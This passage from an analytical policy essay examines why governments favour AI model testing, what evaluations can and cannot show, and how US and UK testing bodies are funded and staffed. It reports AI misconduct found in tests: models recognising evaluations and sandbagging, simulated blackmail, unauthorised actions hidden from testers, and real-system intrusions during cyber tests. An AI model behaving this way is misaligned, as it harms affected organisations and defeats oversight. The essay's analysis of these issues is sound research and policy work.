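The multitask model assumes that visible work earns extra reward but doesn't explain why. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) tries to explain why preparation attracts so little investment. It is mainly about companies' safety frameworks, which set out how a developer will prevent harm but assume that prevention will work. Mengesha still thinks prevention is worth the money. But even prevention that is 99% reliable will sometimes fail, and companies, cloud providers and ministries might then have to discuss their responses for the first time during a crisis.

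Everyone gains a little when society can absorb a shock, but the burden falls on the few who have to slow down, restrict a product or pay to keep staff and equipment on standby. Each of them has a reason to leave the work to the others. Companies also prefer to stay vague about what they would do, because a written commitment weakens their position with regulators and competitors. Warning systems are expensive to maintain, and false alarms damage their credibility. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could avert a catastrophe if they jointly paid enough into a common fund. When the players were unsure where the danger point lay, their contributions collapsed, even though they all wanted to avoid the catastrophe.

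Other fields have found ways to coordinate. In nuclear safety, the International Atomic Energy Agency provides a standard scale for classifying incidents, so officials do not have to argue about terms during an emergency. For pandemics, the International Health Regulations require governments to report warning signs within a set time. In the United States, each critical infrastructure sector has a lead agency that brings operators together in advance. Mengesha does not expect these arrangements to transfer easily. AI incidents are harder to define than reactor accidents or outbreaks, and trust in the older systems took decades to build, often after disasters. Even under the health regulations, countries' capacity lags behind their formal commitments.

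Mengesha proposes that companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies exchange their response plans before a crisis. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios. For each one, participants would file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They would also explain their reasoning, because others cannot predict a decision from its trigger alone. The authority would look for gaps and overlaps, and could restrict access to sensitive plans.

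Good plans might earn a company lighter regulation, access to public computing or the right to bid for government contracts. A company that ignored its own trigger could forfeit a bond. Mengesha thinks the scheme could begin within one country or between two allies, with a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises.

This argument is persuasive about companies but less so about governments, which exist partly to pay for things that benefit everyone a little. It also doesn't explain why policy favours testing over preparation, since safer models benefit everyone too, while the developer bears the cost of a delayed release. Testing may have been favoured because it gave the companies something in return, if Reich is right that they liked being able to say they were not evaluating themselves.

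The remedy also recreates the multitask problem. Mengesha wants the authority to score plans and tie rewards to the scores. That would make preparation visible, but a plan is much easier to score than the ability to carry it out. Mengesha acknowledges that organisations may file detailed plans they cannot or will not follow. Regular exercises would help, since they test people as well as documents.

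### What voters reward

Elected governments might still neglect preparation if voters never rewarded them for it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares votes in American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness, such as flood defences, in about 3,000 counties. Raising relief from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points in a county. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of it prevented about $15 of future damage. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

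The study only partly supports the idea that voters reward whatever they can see. Voters did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, and there was no sign that they noticed the largest ones. They also did not reward relief spending on shared goods, such as clearing debris. Only direct payments to individuals won votes. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, so publicity could still matter.

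An AI evaluation does not give anyone money, and in the study's terms it is itself a form of preparedness. If voters treat AI as they treated floods, they will therefore ignore tests and emergency plans alike, which is not the lesson critics might want to draw.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, doubt that voters are indifferent to prevention. In their national surveys, a large majority of Americans preferred spending on prevention to spending on relief, and supported it even if it meant higher taxes. Ballot measures on prevention also passed as often as other measures did, which suggests that this support is not confined to surveys. They suggest that voters hear little about prevention, perhaps because politicians wrongly believe that the public does not care and so do not publicise it. If so, a government that explained its emergency exercises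 clearly might get some credit for them.

### When solving the visible problem speeds things up

Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, makes a more radical argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to release an AI while the problem remains unsolved. They may release an AI despite an illegible problem. Suppose a powerful model has one problem of each kind. Solving the legible one removes the only obstacle to release, which leaves less time to work on the other. Dai concludes that work on legible problems can do more harm than good, and that explaining an illegible problem to decision-makers is almost as useful as solving it.

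Dai's examples of legible problems include models that help terrorists build biological weapons on request, which is close to what government laboratories test for.

The most common objection in the discussion was that leaders do not wait. One commenter noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving the company's chatbot, Grok. Dai replied that the argument then applies to whichever problems do delay releases. This reply preserves the argument but leaves open how many such problems there are.

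Others thought the model too simple, because problems become legible gradually and working on a half-understood problem is often how other people come to understand it. One commenter argued that a danger is easiest to work on when it is most legible, because researchers can then run experiments on it. Another suggested that problems may be legible because they are important, in which case Dai's advice would move scarce researchers to obscure ones. Dai also anticipates a reply from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that solving a legible problem may be a necessary step towards solving a less legible one.

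Dai was writing about research priorities, but a government's lack of emergency plans fits the definition of an illegible problem fairly well. None of the laws described earlier requires a developer to delay a release until the government is ready for the consequences. Whether testing speeds up releases depends on how strongly the thresholds restrict them. OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-5.5 may have allowed its release. Anthropic's policy did not formally block the release of Mythos Preview, so there was no block for a safeguard to remove.

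### The case for legible rules

Critics of legibility seldom describe the alternative, but Porter imagines a tax system without fixed rules. If the law required only that people pay their fair share, they would plead hardship or point to everything else they had done for society. The state could instead let experts decide what each person owed, and they might even do better than the tax code. But their decisions would vary from place to place, and taxpayers would soon suspect the experts of abusing their power.

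The same goes for frontier AI. A regulator that could impose duties on any company it found worrying would have enormous power over a handful of rivals, all of whom would lobby it. A threshold of 10^25 operations is a poor guide to danger, but it restrains the regulator because outsiders can check it, and a company that crosses it can insist that its competitors face the same duties when they do. The economist Brad DeLong, replying to Scott in Cato Unbound (2010), counted a state's own officials among the threats to civil society and thought that states had not been very good at restraining them.

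Common tests would have a similar benefit, because companies that set different thresholds can reach contradictory conclusions about the same model, as the two dam-building agencies did about one river.

However, Porter's example also shows that a legible rule takes many people to run. Tax accountants find loopholes, the authorities write new regulations to close them, and the accountants look for more. Experts still have to decide who has broken the rules. An AI regulator would face the same contest, especially once developers learned to optimise for whatever it measured. There are good reasons to use legible triggers, but a regulator that relies on them needs to hire more capable officials.

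### Cheap, quick and voluntary

Another, much simpler explanation is that governments began with evaluations because they were cheap and quick and did not require a new law. The American record fits this well. The companies agreed to testing without any statute, and CAISI costs very little. A regulator with the power to stop a release would have needed legislation and probably years of recruitment. Testing is not always quick, as Zero Energy showed. Britain spends much more on its institute than the United States spends on CAISI, but the sum is still small for a government.

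If convenience were all that mattered, governments should have adopted other cheap, voluntary measures about as readily as testing, even those that are hard to score. The smallest version of Mengesha's exchange of plans is one such measure. Yet according to Mengesha, there is still no agreed way to escalate an AI emergency, and nobody knows how the main actors would behave in one. This is only weak evidence for the legibility explanation, because companies' reluctance to reveal their plans would explain it just as well.

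Compulsory rules are a better comparison because legislators did not need the companies' consent. The EU made testing a legal duty, which a preference for cheap voluntary measures cannot explain. California's legislators could have done the same, but SB 53 lets developers choose their tests. If a preference for easy-to-read scores were driving policy everywhere, SB 53 would specify some tests and the NSA's results would be public.

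## What model tests can and cannot tell a government

Governments now have test results to act on. A test shows what one version of a model did on a particular task, with particular tools and a particular budget. A minister usually wants to know something much broader, such as whether criminals could use the model to shut down a hospital. How much the test helps depends largely on whether its result is alarming or reassuring.

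### Success proves more than failure

Tests set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper one, as Barnett and Thiergart argued in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). If a model breaks into a simulated network, it has that ability, but if it fails, the testers may not have drawn out its full ability.

For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw, on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) called CyberSecEval 2. Researchers on the Naptime project then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

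Repeating a test doesn't solve this problem. A model that fails ten attempts out of ten could still have a true success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. After a hundred straight failures, that upper limit drops to 3%. But both figures apply only if the set-up stays the same, and more runs with the old scaffold would never have revealed the 71%.

A government also learns little about the next model when the current one fails a test. Companies hope that milder "precursor" abilities will appear well before dangerous ones, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that this gap is not guaranteed. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded at Zero Energy, and that result gave no warning of how well GPT-6 Astra would do. Counting the steps a model completes, as is possible with UK AISI's earlier 32-step attack, should give more warning.

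Tests can also be too easy. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research have saturated: models score so highly that the tests can no longer separate a strong model from a much stronger one. According to a blogger's guide to the company's latest risk assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept its rating for this risk at "low" but was noticeably less confident in it.

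Governments usually need to know what likely attackers could do, though, rather than a strict upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests can help with this in principle. If testers are better than attackers at drawing out a model's dangerous abilities, their failure is good evidence that attackers will fail too. Testers can have real advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training. They lose most of that advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. A hostile state may also have better specialists than the testers. A government could therefore take reassurance about amateurs from the testers' failure but learn very little about what a foreign intelligence service could do.

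### Abilities added after the test

Users can also make a model more capable after its developer has finished with it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these improvements "non-model gains" and sort them by source. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind and the other two at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

An inference gain comes from using more computation to run a model, for instance by letting it reason for longer. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally better model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). This extra computation does not count towards the legal thresholds in Europe or California, which are based on the computation used in training.

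A systems gain comes from better tools, prompts or scaffolds, like the scaffold that greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's score. Building a good scaffold takes some skill, but once someone publishes the design, anyone can copy it. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code.

An asset gain comes from something the developer and testers do not have, such as classified data on software flaws or a laboratory's records of dangerous pathogens. The paper cites research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would. It acknowledges that the gain from restricted assets is hard to estimate because outsiders cannot test with them.

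Critics of this argument reply that the underlying model still limits what any scaffold can do, and that the most impressive systems use models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept that the model matters, but argue that more people can reach a dangerous level of ability as the cheaper models improve, even if the best achievable performance stays the same. This seems right, but the paper supports it with striking examples rather than a measurement of how large the gains usually are. Some of its remedies would also give new responsibilities to cloud providers and companies that build products on other firms' models, which is convenient for a model developer.

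Their most practical suggestion is to test what someone with a given budget could get out of a model in a given time, rather than the most the model could ever do. Zero Energy comes close to this, since its published results include the time and cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. Those figures are more useful to a minister than a success rate, because officials can compare them with the resources of an actual criminal group. But such results go out of date when someone finds a better scaffold, so somebody has to keep testing models that are already on sale.

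### Models that recognise a test

Testing is even harder if the model can tell it is being tested. Test scenarios often look artificial, and models learn from text that includes descriptions of earlier tests. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use. It might also deliberately do badly at a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of testing may be more widespread than the company believes, and that models may have stronger hidden abilities.

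In a made-up example, officials think there is a 20% chance that a model would sabotage its users' work in certain circumstances. The model passes a test that never raises a false alarm and that catches 90% of such models if they don't realise they are being tested.

| Share of sabotaging models that recognise the test and behave well | Chance that the model is a saboteur after it passes |
|---|---|
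| None | 2.4% |
| Half | 12.1% |
| 90% | 18.5% |

In the last case the officials have learned almost nothing. If the model had failed, they would have been equally sure of the problem in all three cases.

In a simulation, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs of one set-up. Several later models never did so in the original test, but the company warned that their prior knowledge of the test might have affected the results, as Exame reported in *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026).

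A bad test result can be hard to interpret when a model mistakes real systems for a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. A model might do things in a supposed exercise that it would not do elsewhere, but the affected organisations still suffered a real intrusion.

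### Questions that public tests leave out

The EU's code of practice lists 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies that developers should consider when they assess systemic risk. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, checked how well public benchmarks cover that list. They took six sets of questions, 194,955 questions in total. Leading developers commonly report results on five of the sets. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with the categories each one tested. The researchers then compared three language models with the experts and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with the experts best, label the rest. A question could count towards several categories.

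| Category in the EU code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state false things as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-modification | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
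| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 |

Even the large numbers are less impressive than they look. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. They count as hallucination questions because a wrong answer is a false statement, so a model that doesn't know some anatomy would count as hallucinating.

The zeros do not show that nobody tests for these things, because the study left out confidential evaluations by groups such as METR and a biosecurity benchmark, SecureBio, that both OpenAI and Anthropic report using. Counting questions is also a crude way to measure coverage, since a test as elaborate as Zero Energy would add only one to the cyber total. Prandi and colleagues go too far when they say that there are no established methods for spotting the missing abilities, but they are right about the narrower point that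 a developer cannot show it has assessed the EU's systemic risks by citing public benchmark scores alone.

A test on the right subject can still give misleading results. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has warned that results can change when testers switch from multiple-choice to open-ended questions or rearrange the options. Results also depend on which scenarios testers choose. In one simulation that Exame describes, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took unauthorised action in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. The researchers cautioned that they had picked scenarios to find failures, and that 20 runs per model could not support a general safety ranking.

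### What happens after release

Some of these problems would be less serious if governments had good information about how models behave in ordinary use, but CAISI's own researchers found that they do not. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), Rao, Keller and colleagues concluded that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary for monitoring AI after release were still "nascent". They had held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers.

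Their report divides monitoring into six kinds: whether a system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society. Each has its own difficulties. A company may have to combine records from many different computers to see what its system did, and an AI that deceives its users will be hard to catch. Companies also share little information about incidents. The report notes that people with the right skills are hard to hire, and four of its eight authors had left NIST by the time it came out.

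CAISI's main job is testing, so it deserves credit for publishing this report. Controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and a model may respond differently to the same input on different days. But the report surveys expert opinion and existing research, and does not measure how many harms go unnoticed for lack of monitoring.

### The measurement trap

"Escaping AI's Measurement Trap", a summer 2026 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, explains why tests might get worse as governments rely on them more. It starts from Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975 in work on monetary policy. Once people know which measure they will be judged by, they work to improve that measure instead of what it was meant to track.

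In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency learned that Volkswagen's engineers had written software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and changed its performance until the test ended. An AI developer could do something similar. More worryingly, the essay suggests that a model could learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

The essay exaggerates how directly models adapt to evaluations. It describes them as adapting while an evaluation is still going on, but most current models do not keep learning after training, as Goemans and colleagues note. The adaptation usually happens between versions, when developers train on similar tasks or when test questions leak into the training data. OpenAI disclosed such a leak for GPT-4.

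Goodhart's law also affects some results more than others. A developer that trained a model to do well at Zero Energy would get a model that was good at breaking into networks, so a high score would still reflect that ability. A model can more easily score well on measures of good behaviour without behaving well. Ryan gives Anthropic's example of a test that counts refusals, where a model that refused every question about suicide would score well but leave people in crisis without help.

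The essay proposes three design principles. Under "reflexive oversight", overseers regularly ask whether they are still measuring the right thing. If a social media platform is judged by how long users stay, for example, engineers, independent researchers and affected users would meet to consider who was being harmed. "Metrics pluralism" means using several measures that keep one another in check. A hiring system might have to choose suitable candidates, select at similar rates from different groups, and work equally well on new kinds of applicant. The third principle is to learn why a test stopped working before replacing it. The essay adds that every major evaluation framework should expire unless someone confirms that it still works.

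All of this takes people and authority, because somebody has to call the meetings, pay evaluators who are independent of the developer, and declare a test obsolete. The essay itself cites the US Food and Drug Administration, which has companies explain in advance how they will modify an AI medical device and how they will check the changes. That works because the agency already has reviewers and can keep a device off the market. No American agency has comparable authority over frontier models.

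Of the essay's principles, metrics pluralism would probably work best without such institutions. Companies, METR and government laboratories already test some of the same models in different ways, although METR and the government laboratories depend on companies to grant access voluntarily. Reflexive oversight would be little more than a company reviewing itself. Expiry dates could do harm, because a test might lapse with nobody available to renew or replace it. The essay makes a good case for building institutions, but its principles cannot replace them.

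### An outside review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk rating for catastrophes caused by misaligned models (those with aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low" (ITmedia, *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*). METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that judgement in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

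Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July. They reached that view mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had persuaded them. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

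This should worry a government more than the word "low" implies. Saying that a model is not capable enough puts an upper bound on its ability, and tests are worst at establishing upper bounds. Evidence from outside the laboratory can help. METR's March review of Claude Opus 4.6 relied partly on the weeks that the model had already spent in public use (METR, 2026). Unreleased models have no such record, and the conclusion that a model is not capable enough needs revisiting whenever a more capable one arrives.

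Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions. METR had much better access for a second review, which covered the company's claims about automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

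### What UK AISI has found

The best argument for government testing is that it finds things a developer's own checks might miss. On 4 August 2026 UK AISI reported on cyber tests in which it had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) later examined these tests.

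The sample is small, so the true rate under those conditions could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, assuming the runs were independent. Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were also switched off, so the figure does not predict how often a released product would do the same. Even without a precise rate, a government can learn from the test that the behaviour is possible.

UK AISI was partly responsible for the incident because it had deliberately given the model internet access. This was its standard practice for cyber tests at the time, but it has since ended the practice. A public laboratory that tests dangerous models can itself cause harm, so somebody needs to check its precautions.

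Anthropic might have found this behaviour on its own. It had disclosed three of its four incidents on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of its cyber tests. But it had overlooked a set of transcripts, which it found only in August while assembling material for METR. These contained the fourth incident, from January, so an outside request for evidence had revealed a problem before METR examined anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

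UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed at Zero Energy, which makes the success of the newer models easier to interpret. The failure suggests that the test was not too easy, despite its misconfigured router, but it cannot show that GPT-5.6 Sol is harmless.

The Mythos 5 finding, by contrast, did not come from a score. The test was supposed to measure whether the model could retrieve the data, and a table of successes and failures would have left out what the model did to strangers while trying.

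## Technical expertise inside government

UK AISI's staff had to look beyond the score to see that Mythos 5's behaviour outside its test was the more important result. A government can pay a contractor to run a test, but it needs its own experts to choose what to test, judge a developer's evidence, advise ministers quickly and write rules that work.

Choosing a test is a technical decision. In July 2026 UK AISI warned that a cyber test run on a small computing budget can make a model look less dangerous than it is, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). It added that the most informative tests may be expensive. An official who did not know this and put a test out to tender might well accept the cheapest bid, and the government would then pay for a test that falsely reassured it.

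Officials also have to judge what companies tell them. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that a regulator can order a company to be transparent and still be unable to tell whether it has complied. Their argument is theoretical, but Anthropic's biological weapons trials show how this could happen. Anthropic reported the results without confidence intervals, and an official would need a little training in statistics to notice the omission.

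Ministers may need advice within days. In Britain, UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, so someone who understands the test results can explain them in person. In the United States, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its strongest models at the time, from foreign users in June 2026, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. CAISI seems to have run its own tests only days earlier, but nobody had to consider the results, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that they had little influence on the decision.

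Jennifer Pahlka's *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024) describes a policymaker in charge of a health data programme. As guidance about the risks of AI began to circulate, the policymaker told researchers that certain programs supplying data could not use "algorithms". Almost any data analysis uses algorithms, so the rule would have banned the programme's ordinary work. The agency eventually resolved the problem.

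Some of these experts can work outside government. METR, a nonprofit, wrote the most searching review of Anthropic's risk report, though it sees only what companies agree to show it. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids worth about €9 million for outside technical help with assessing general-purpose models, but its own staff still have to write the specification and notice if the work is poor.

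### What the testing bodies have to work with

UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models by July 2026, according to its parent department's annual report (DSIT, 2026). The Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff. That total includes lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office also promotes the use of AI in Europe, so it probably has far fewer people who could check a model evaluation. UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer.

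| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | $10m appropriation, or about $15m with a loan (2026) | About £66m (2026) | Part of the Commission's wider budget |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's (2026) | More than 100 technical staff (2026) | More than 125 of all kinds (2025) |
| Pay | Federal scales | Mostly £65,000 to £145,000 (August 2026) | EU scales, often on temporary contracts |
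| Leadership | Two directors left between April and July 2026; acting head since | Interim director from September 2025; chief executive by December 2026 | One director from 2024 into 2025 |

Published comparisons of the British and American budgets disagree, mainly because they count the American money differently. CAISI received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal technology upgrades. The loan covers two years, so Transformer adds half of it to this year's appropriation, for a total of about $15 million.

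Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* puts the British body's annual budget at about £66 million. That is about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converted £120 million to $161 million in October. This is 5.9 times $15 million, which matches Transformer's "almost six times", and 8.9 times $10 million, slightly more than the eightfold lead in the Associated Press report on ABC News. Rounding, an older budget or a different exchange rate could explain the gap between 8.9 and eight. The sixfold figure better reflects what the two bodies can spend this year, but because the loan will run out, the larger figure better reflects the funding they can rely on.

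The British lead will probably grow. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for UK AISI, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the government spread this money over three years, for example, UK AISI's annual budget would rise to about £106 million.

The benefit of the extra money is harder to show. CAISI's 40-odd evaluations cannot be compared directly with UK AISI's 30 models, because one model can go through several evaluations. Transformer uses a better measure, the vulnerabilities listed in documents that developers publish with their models. Those for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. This is some evidence that the better-funded laboratory finds more, although CAISI also works in classified settings and may have reported problems privately.

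Both bodies are tiny compared with a mature safety regulator. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had about 2,800 staff and a budget of roughly $940 million in fiscal 2024, most of which it recovered through fees on the companies it regulates. That is about $10 million for each of the country's 94 operating reactors, as much as CAISI's total funding from Congress. The per-reactor figure somewhat overstates spending on reactors, because the commission also oversees medical and industrial uses of radioactive material. The commission also licenses and inspects plants, while CAISI has no licensing or inspection role. A testing laboratory does not need 2,800 people, but a body that had to approve frontier models and inspect their developers would need many more than CAISI has.

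### CAISI's leadership in 2026

CAISI spent much of 2026 without a settled leader. Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, became director in April but held the post for only four days. The White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post account cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The administration was already in a dispute with the company over military uses of its models.

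Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and been a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. Fall resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that a department official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. By SAN's count, Fall was the third head of CAISI to leave in about a year. NIST director Arvind Raman became acting head while still running NIST, and CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

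In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said the aim was to fix poor coordination with the Commerce Department. But within six weeks, on 19 November, the administration dismissed Cairncross, reportedly for lacking strong cyber credentials, according to IT Brew's *Changes in the White House and throughout the sector*.

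UK AISI has had changes at the top as well. Its interim director from September 2025, Adam Beaumont, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, where he had been chief AI officer, and Henry de Zoete was chief executive by the end of 2026. In July the government also said it would move the institute into the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly. So both governments brought their AI testers closer to the centre in the same year. Britain was moving a whole institute whose senior staff already advised the Prime Minister, which is much less disruptive than taking three officials out of a small agency with no permanent head. (Whether the centre of government is the right place for them is a question about independence as well as expertise.)

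### Twenty million dollars or a hundred

No statute specifically establishes CAISI, so an administration could abolish it or give it different work. Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would put it into law and authorise $20 million a year, which Congress would still have to appropriate separately. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026.

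Obernolte thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million a year. Accounts differ on why the bill does not include that figure, though both may be true. FedScoop reports that Obernolte proposed an amendment and then withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI would need. Transformer's sources blame a House rule that caps what a new bill can give an agency, currently at $20 million. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the larger sum.

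With $20 million, CAISI could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better", according to Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI. UK AISI would still have more than four times as much. With $100 million, CAISI's budget would exceed UK AISI's current budget, though perhaps not UK AISI's budget after the new British funding arrives.

The best argument for the larger figure is that lawmakers want CAISI to do more. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license and oversee independent organisations that audit AI models. CAISI would then need staff who can judge auditors as well as staff who run tests. Even without that job, better tests would cost more if UK AISI is right about computing budgets. But $100 million is a round number rather than a costed estimate, and an agency that cannot keep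 a director would struggle to hire well enough to spend it quickly. Giving CAISI a permanent legal footing and then raising its budget in stages seems more sensible than waiting for agreement on the full amount.

OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press report on ABC News. That fits Reich's view that testing suits the companies. OpenAI's request is no reason to refuse the money, but it suggests that a larger laboratory will win support more easily than the rest of the reform.

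### Hiring people who could earn more elsewhere

Pay is the obvious obstacle. Kratsios told the House science committee in July that the people CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted an organisation that could recruit talented people for "tours of duty", meaning a few years in government between other jobs.

Britain has tried special pay at its AI Security Institute. According to a job advertisement from August 2026, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, each recruit gets a base salary plus a "technical allowance", outside the usual framework for government technology jobs. At the highest level the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, which nearly doubles the salary. The government pays pension contributions only on the base.

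The total, £145,000, is about $195,000, almost exactly the normal ceiling on the main American federal pay scale ($195,200 in 2025). Britain's special pay therefore takes its best-paid experts only to about the level that senior American officials can already reach, so pay alone probably does not explain UK AISI's success in recruiting. The same advertisement also offers early access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power, and opportunities to publish. CAISI has early access too, but in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models, which many researchers would consider a loss.

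Another obstacle is the way governments screen applicants. Pahlka describes the case of Jack Cable, who beat 600 other security researchers in a 2017 contest to find flaws in the Pentagon's software. The team that ran the contest encouraged him to apply for a job. His application listed the programming tools he had used, but a human resources officer did not recognise them and rejected it. When the team objected, Cable was advised to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and apply again. The Pentagon eventually hired him after increasingly senior officials intervened.

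An inexpensive remedy is to have experts in a field assess the candidates. The US Digital Service and the federal personnel office ran a pilot of this approach, and managers were happier with the people they got. Pahlka writes that the practice is legal, though many officials believe it is not. The Biden administration also gave agencies "direct hire authority" for AI jobs, which removed some of the usual restrictions. Pahlka calls the results middling. Part of the trouble was that agencies did not know what they wanted the new people to do.

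Tours of duty would bring in people who know how the leading companies work, but they have drawbacks. An expert who leaves after two years takes a lot of knowledge away, and half the people who wrote CAISI's report on monitoring had left NIST before it came out. Someone who hopes to return to a company may also treat it leniently. Governments can manage that risk by keeping people away from cases that involve a former or likely future employer. Removing anyone who has worked for an unpopular company is a much worse solution, since few people outside the developers have worked on frontier models. UK AISI advertises that its leaders have run teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

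Even a successful laboratory leaves most of the state unchanged. While UK AISI was growing, DSIT still listed a failure to build enough digital skills across government as one of its principal risks. UK AISI is close to what Fukuyama meant by an island of excellence.

### Mandates without competence

Legislators who worry about AI usually respond by adding duties for officials. Pahlka, a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center think tank, argues that this can backfire when the officials who carry them out lack the skill or the freedom to use judgement. Her essay covers the government's own use of AI and explicitly excludes the regulation of private companies.

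Pahlka's main example is FISMA, a law on the security of federal computer systems. It lists about 300 security measures, and a competent team is supposed to choose the ones that suit its software. But several layers of managers have to approve the launch, and most of them cannot tell which measures matter. If something goes wrong, a manager who let the team skip 35 measures will look careless, so the safe course for managers is to demand all 300. This can add months or years to a project and takes time away from testing, so a sensible law makes the software less secure. Pahlka calls this a "cascade of rigidity" because each level of the hierarchy reads the rules more strictly than the one above.

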